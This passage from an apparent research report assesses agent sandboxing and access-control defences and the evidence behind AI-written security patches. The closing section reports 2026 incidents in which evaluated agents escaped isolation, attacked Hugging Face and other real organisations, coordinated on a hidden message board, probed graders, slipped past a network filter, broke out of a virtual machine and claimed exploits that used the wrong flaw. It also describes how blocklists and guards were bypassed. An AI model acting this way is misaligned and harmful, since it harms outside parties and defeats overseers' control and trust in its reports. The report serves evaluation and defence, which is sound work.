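Rashidi's survey includes five papers on isolation and six on access control (rules about what an agent may do with its tools and data). None of them compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark, so they don't show whether a good sandbox makes permission rules unnecessary, or how much the two achieve together. Joos and Pradel's evaluation of AgentBouncer doesn't show this either, because they didn't compare it with an ordinary sandbox. Rashidi acknowledges that his search wasn't exhaustive, so he may have missed a comparison.

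The survey also finds that researchers mostly test defences against attacks they wrote themselves. One paper it covers examined 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public projects and found that 69.0% to 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. None of the isolation or access-control papers tests its defence against those bypasses. These percentages apply to lists that match a command's text, so they are little evidence about rules that the kernel enforces.

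Two studies published after the survey do run both kinds of defence on the same tests. In Commey's study, 66 of his 74 attacks succeeded when the only defence was a list of permitted tools. Adding the kind of command sandbox that current coding agents use reduced this to 56, and with ZTAC, 2 succeeded. He attributes the failures to checks that approve a name, such as a path or a command, when the effect depends on what the name refers to. Commey designed both ZTAC and the attacks, which probably favours ZTAC, although ten of the attacks replay incidents that others had disclosed.

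Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, found that combining the two can undo some of the protection. Some of their tasks required the agent to upload a report to an approved service, and an attacker tried to get a secret included in the upload. They tested a sandbox with no network access, first alone and then with a guard that approved requests for the harness to send on the agent's behalf:

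- With the sandbox alone, no attack caused harm, but every legitimate upload failed. The agent completed 6 of 8 harmless runs in a first set and 12 of 24 in a larger one.
- With the guard as well, the uploads worked again, but secrets also got out, because the guard checked where a request was going and not what it contained.
- When the researchers added a check on the content, all the harmless tasks that had worked without any defence worked again, but two attacks in the larger set still got a secret past it.

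In a later test, the researchers allowed only uploads that matched an exact format. This blocked both attacks but also rejected two harmless variations in formatting. A version that accepted those variations still blocked both attacks, though it was tested in only four runs. The study used one local model and a small set of tasks that the researchers had already explored, so it shows that such a combination can fail but not how often.

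## Evidence from real use

A program decides whether a patch passes a benchmark, but in a real project that decision belongs to the maintainers, who have to look after the code afterwards. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began reporting thousands of flaws that their models had found, some with proposed fixes, and both published counts of what happened to those reports.

### What a merged patch shows

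A maintainer who merges a patch has usually judged that the flaw matters and that the change is readable and fits the project. Benchmarks rarely test any of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass SWE-bench. Those patches were for general bugs, so the share may differ for security flaws.

Maintainers can also turn down a correct patch. The file server's maintainers might refuse a sound repair to all three handlers because they are about to replace those handlers or would rather write the fix themselves. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security firm privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python networking library. The library's maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. Users benefited, but a count of accepted agent patches would not include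 these fixes.

Merged patches can also be wrong. In October 2026, Trail of Bits checked more than 130 of its merged changes and found 21 regressions, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). Sixteen broke functionality, four broke builds or tests, and one made the software slower. The firm says none weakened a security protection. If each regression came from a different change, about 16% of the merged changes caused a regression, even though engineers had worked on them and maintainers had accepted them.

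A stricter measure is whether a fix holds up after release. ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* (2026) covers Terra Security's analysis of open-source fixes on GitHub. The share reported as broken within 90 days rose from below 0.5% to 2.3% in 2026. Terra doesn't blame AI-written patches for the rise, which could also come from more people and agents looking for flaws in published fixes.

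Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install agent-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing and testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). The number of installations would therefore be even weaker evidence of quality than the number of merged patches.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to find flaws in important software. About 50 partners used the model on their own code, and Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

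For the open-source work, Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard. On 2 November 2026, it showed:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May the share was 6% (97 of 1,596), according to the dashboard text that Openwall (2026) reproduced. A finding counts as patched when the maintainers have created and released a fix, so the count of 629 patched findings doesn't measure how many patches an agent wrote or how many of an agent's patches maintainers accepted.

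Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives several reasons for the low number in May. Many reports were less than 90 days old, the usual period that maintainers get before details become public, and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The first reason has weakened since, although many reports in the November total are still recent.

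Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Anthropic says customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after it launched a code-scanning product. It attributes the speed largely to these companies not having to wait for volunteer maintainers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* adds that many partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches, but it doesn't give a count of how many of those patches they kept.

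#### The dispute over the figures

Some reports give a much lower number of fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports 217. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, got this figure by counting the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a list of individual findings that accompanies the dashboard.

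The two sources already differed in September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger showed 202. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, couldn't reconcile them. The ledger probably lags behind the dashboard, because Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches. Garrity has also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's findings, about twice the ledger's number of fixes. By either source's count, most of the reported flaws remain unfixed.

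Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the reviewed findings are real. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in the ledger. Duplicates don't contradict the claim, because Anthropic counts a real bug as a true positive even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The 94.2% therefore doesn't measure how many of the findings maintainers need to patch.

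Claude's severity ratings are a clearer problem. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Eighteen other findings had a fix before Anthropic reported them.

The outside firms can't review everything, so Anthropic now sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them. These account for 3,225 of the 5,087 reports. VulnCheck examined 34 such reports to curl, a widely used data transfer program. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and they had not yet assessed the other nine. This is a small sample from one project, and it doesn't contradict the 94.2% figure, which covers different findings and includes bugs that a maintainer wouldn't treat as vulnerabilities. But maintainers have to sort unreviewed reports themselves,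 which takes time they could spend on fixes.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust figures it doesn't support with details. Anthropic replies that publishing details before users have installed the fixes would put them at risk. That is a good reason to withhold an exploit, but Anthropic could still publish how many agent-written patches maintainers had accepted, edited or rejected.

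### Daybreak and Patch the Planet

Patch the Planet, a project in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme Daybreak, does count patches. Engineers from Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source projects that have agreed to take part. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, reassess severity, and develop and test fixes. The maintainers decide what to merge.

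In the first week, the engineers opened 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) across 19 projects, and maintainers merged 37. Some added tests or new features rather than security repairs, and Trail of Bits thinks its best contributions may not have been bug or security fixes.

The project's counter, on Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, had grown considerably by early November 2026:

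| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Issues found, in 72 codebases | 2,055 |
| Issues still waiting for a patch | 1,376 |
| Patches written | 679 |
| Patches still open | 207 |
| Patches merged | 472 |

Maintainers had merged 70% of the patches written, but the merged patches covered only 23% of the issues found. Neither is a final success rate, because work continues on the rest. Progress on patches had slowed. On 25 October, the counter showed 1,995 issues, 679 patches written and 466 merged. Over the following days, the team found 60 more issues and maintainers merged six more patches, but the number of patches written didn't change.

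The 70% is also a result of engineers and agents working together, not a success rate for agents alone. In Patch the Planet, an engineer spends a full week on each codebase, and the counter doesn't separate patches by who drafted them. One maintainer said in a testimonial that the patches "only needed minor tweaks on our side", so maintainers wrote some of the merged code too. Mierczuk and colleagues found in their FLAWED study that most agent patches for six complex flaws were faulty, and they recommend this kind of oversight by engineers who know the code.

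Agents don't always repair the flaws found through the project. OpenAI's October post *Patch the Planet* describes a critical flaw in PHP that the security firm Calif found with GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's maintainers led the fixes, while OpenAI and other companies helped prepare protections before the flaw became public.

#### The Linux run

In October, OpenAI's own security team took a more automated approach, in which agents searched the Linux kernel and reported 2,308 possible bugs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them and wrote exploits for the most promising. The agents ended up with 948 distinct flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and the system wrote a patch for each.

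Security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. OpenAI says it has sent hundreds of reports and patches, but it hasn't said how many the maintainers accepted. Help Net Security reports that 61 of the bugs had fixes in the main kernel after ten days and another 43 had fixes in preparation. These shouldn't be counted as accepted agent patches, because Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) attributes the more than 100 fixes from that period to other contributors and describes them as fixes for other bugs.

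In an early stage of the work, agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but 20 used a different flaw from the one assigned. The human review matters for repair as well as for attack, because a correct patch for the assigned flaw would appear to fail if a grader used one of those 20 exploits as its proof of concept. OpenAI has since added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

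### Google and GitHub

According to Google's figures, reported by Groß (2026) in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, the company's Big Sleep agent found 45 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine in six months, compared with 37 for a conventional fuzzer. Only about a quarter of the bugs overlapped, so using both is worthwhile. The comparison doesn't cover repairs.

GitHub sells a repair agent, Agentic Autofix, that reruns the scanner that raised an alert and the project's tests. Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI* (2026) reports a GitHub executive's claim that customers using the previous version, which only suggested fixes, fixed their backlog of security alerts at four times the rate of a human-only baseline. The figure is GitHub's own, and customers who turned the tool on may already have been trying harder to clear their backlogs. A closed alert also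 shows only that the scanner no longer flags the code.

In a separate pilot, GitHub and Microsoft had people filter AI findings before they reached maintainers. The companies reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

### How developers' counts select for success

A benchmark fixes its tasks in advance and counts every failure. The companies' counts leave out failures at several points:

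- Projects have to agree to take part in Patch the Planet, and Trail of Bits chooses among those that apply. Their maintainers are probably more willing than most to accept help.
- Engineers remove weak findings and improve patches before maintainers see them. A hundred bad drafts that never leave the firm don't lower the acceptance rate.
- The Patch the Planet counter has no line for rejected patches. The 472 merged and 207 open ones add up to exactly 679, so either maintainers haven't rejected a single patch or the total excludes those they did.
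- The companies choose which examples and testimonials to publish.

Some omissions lower the number of repairs the companies can claim. Trail of Bits' first-week count left out most of the work it had done through private channels, and Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers release without an announcement. Correcting these counts still wouldn't show how often an agent's patch was wrong.

A more informative count would include every flaw given to an agent, even those it failed to patch, and record whether people edited the patch, whether maintainers merged it, and whether it still worked months later. Trail of Bits took a useful step by checking for regressions among patches it had already counted as successes.

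### Security tests that reached real systems

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents had acted against real targets during security tests. In most of these tests, the agents' task was to attack something. The incidents show what can happen when isolation fails, but they don't establish how often agents act unsafely during repair work.

The largest incident took place from 11 to 13 July, when agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and it published a technical report in August.

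METR's investigation, published the same month, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Isolation therefore failed both between the agents and between the evaluation and the outside world. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Agents in repair benchmarks have also searched for the grader's files, but without attacking another company to get them.

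OpenAI paused part of its model training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

Anthropic's incidents came from misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that three Claude models had breached three real organisations during these tests. One of the models produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In late August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

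In the AISI tests described earlier, the agents had an open internet connection and no safety classifiers. Their 19 unsanctioned actions did no known harm, but only because the agents failed.

A stronger boundary can also fail if the agent is good enough at attacking it. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine of the kind used to confine agents, and it escaped three times. In the last escape, it found three previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working exploit. The test measures an agent's ability to escape when asked, not how often it would try on its own.

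Repair work can need some of the same precautions, because an agent often has to attack a program to check its patch. Suppose the file server's repository contains a settings file with the address of the company's live server. If the agent sends its test request for `../../etc/passwd` to that address, it attacks a real system while doing its assigned job. The same mistake produces only a connection error when the agent's network access is limited to the local copy.
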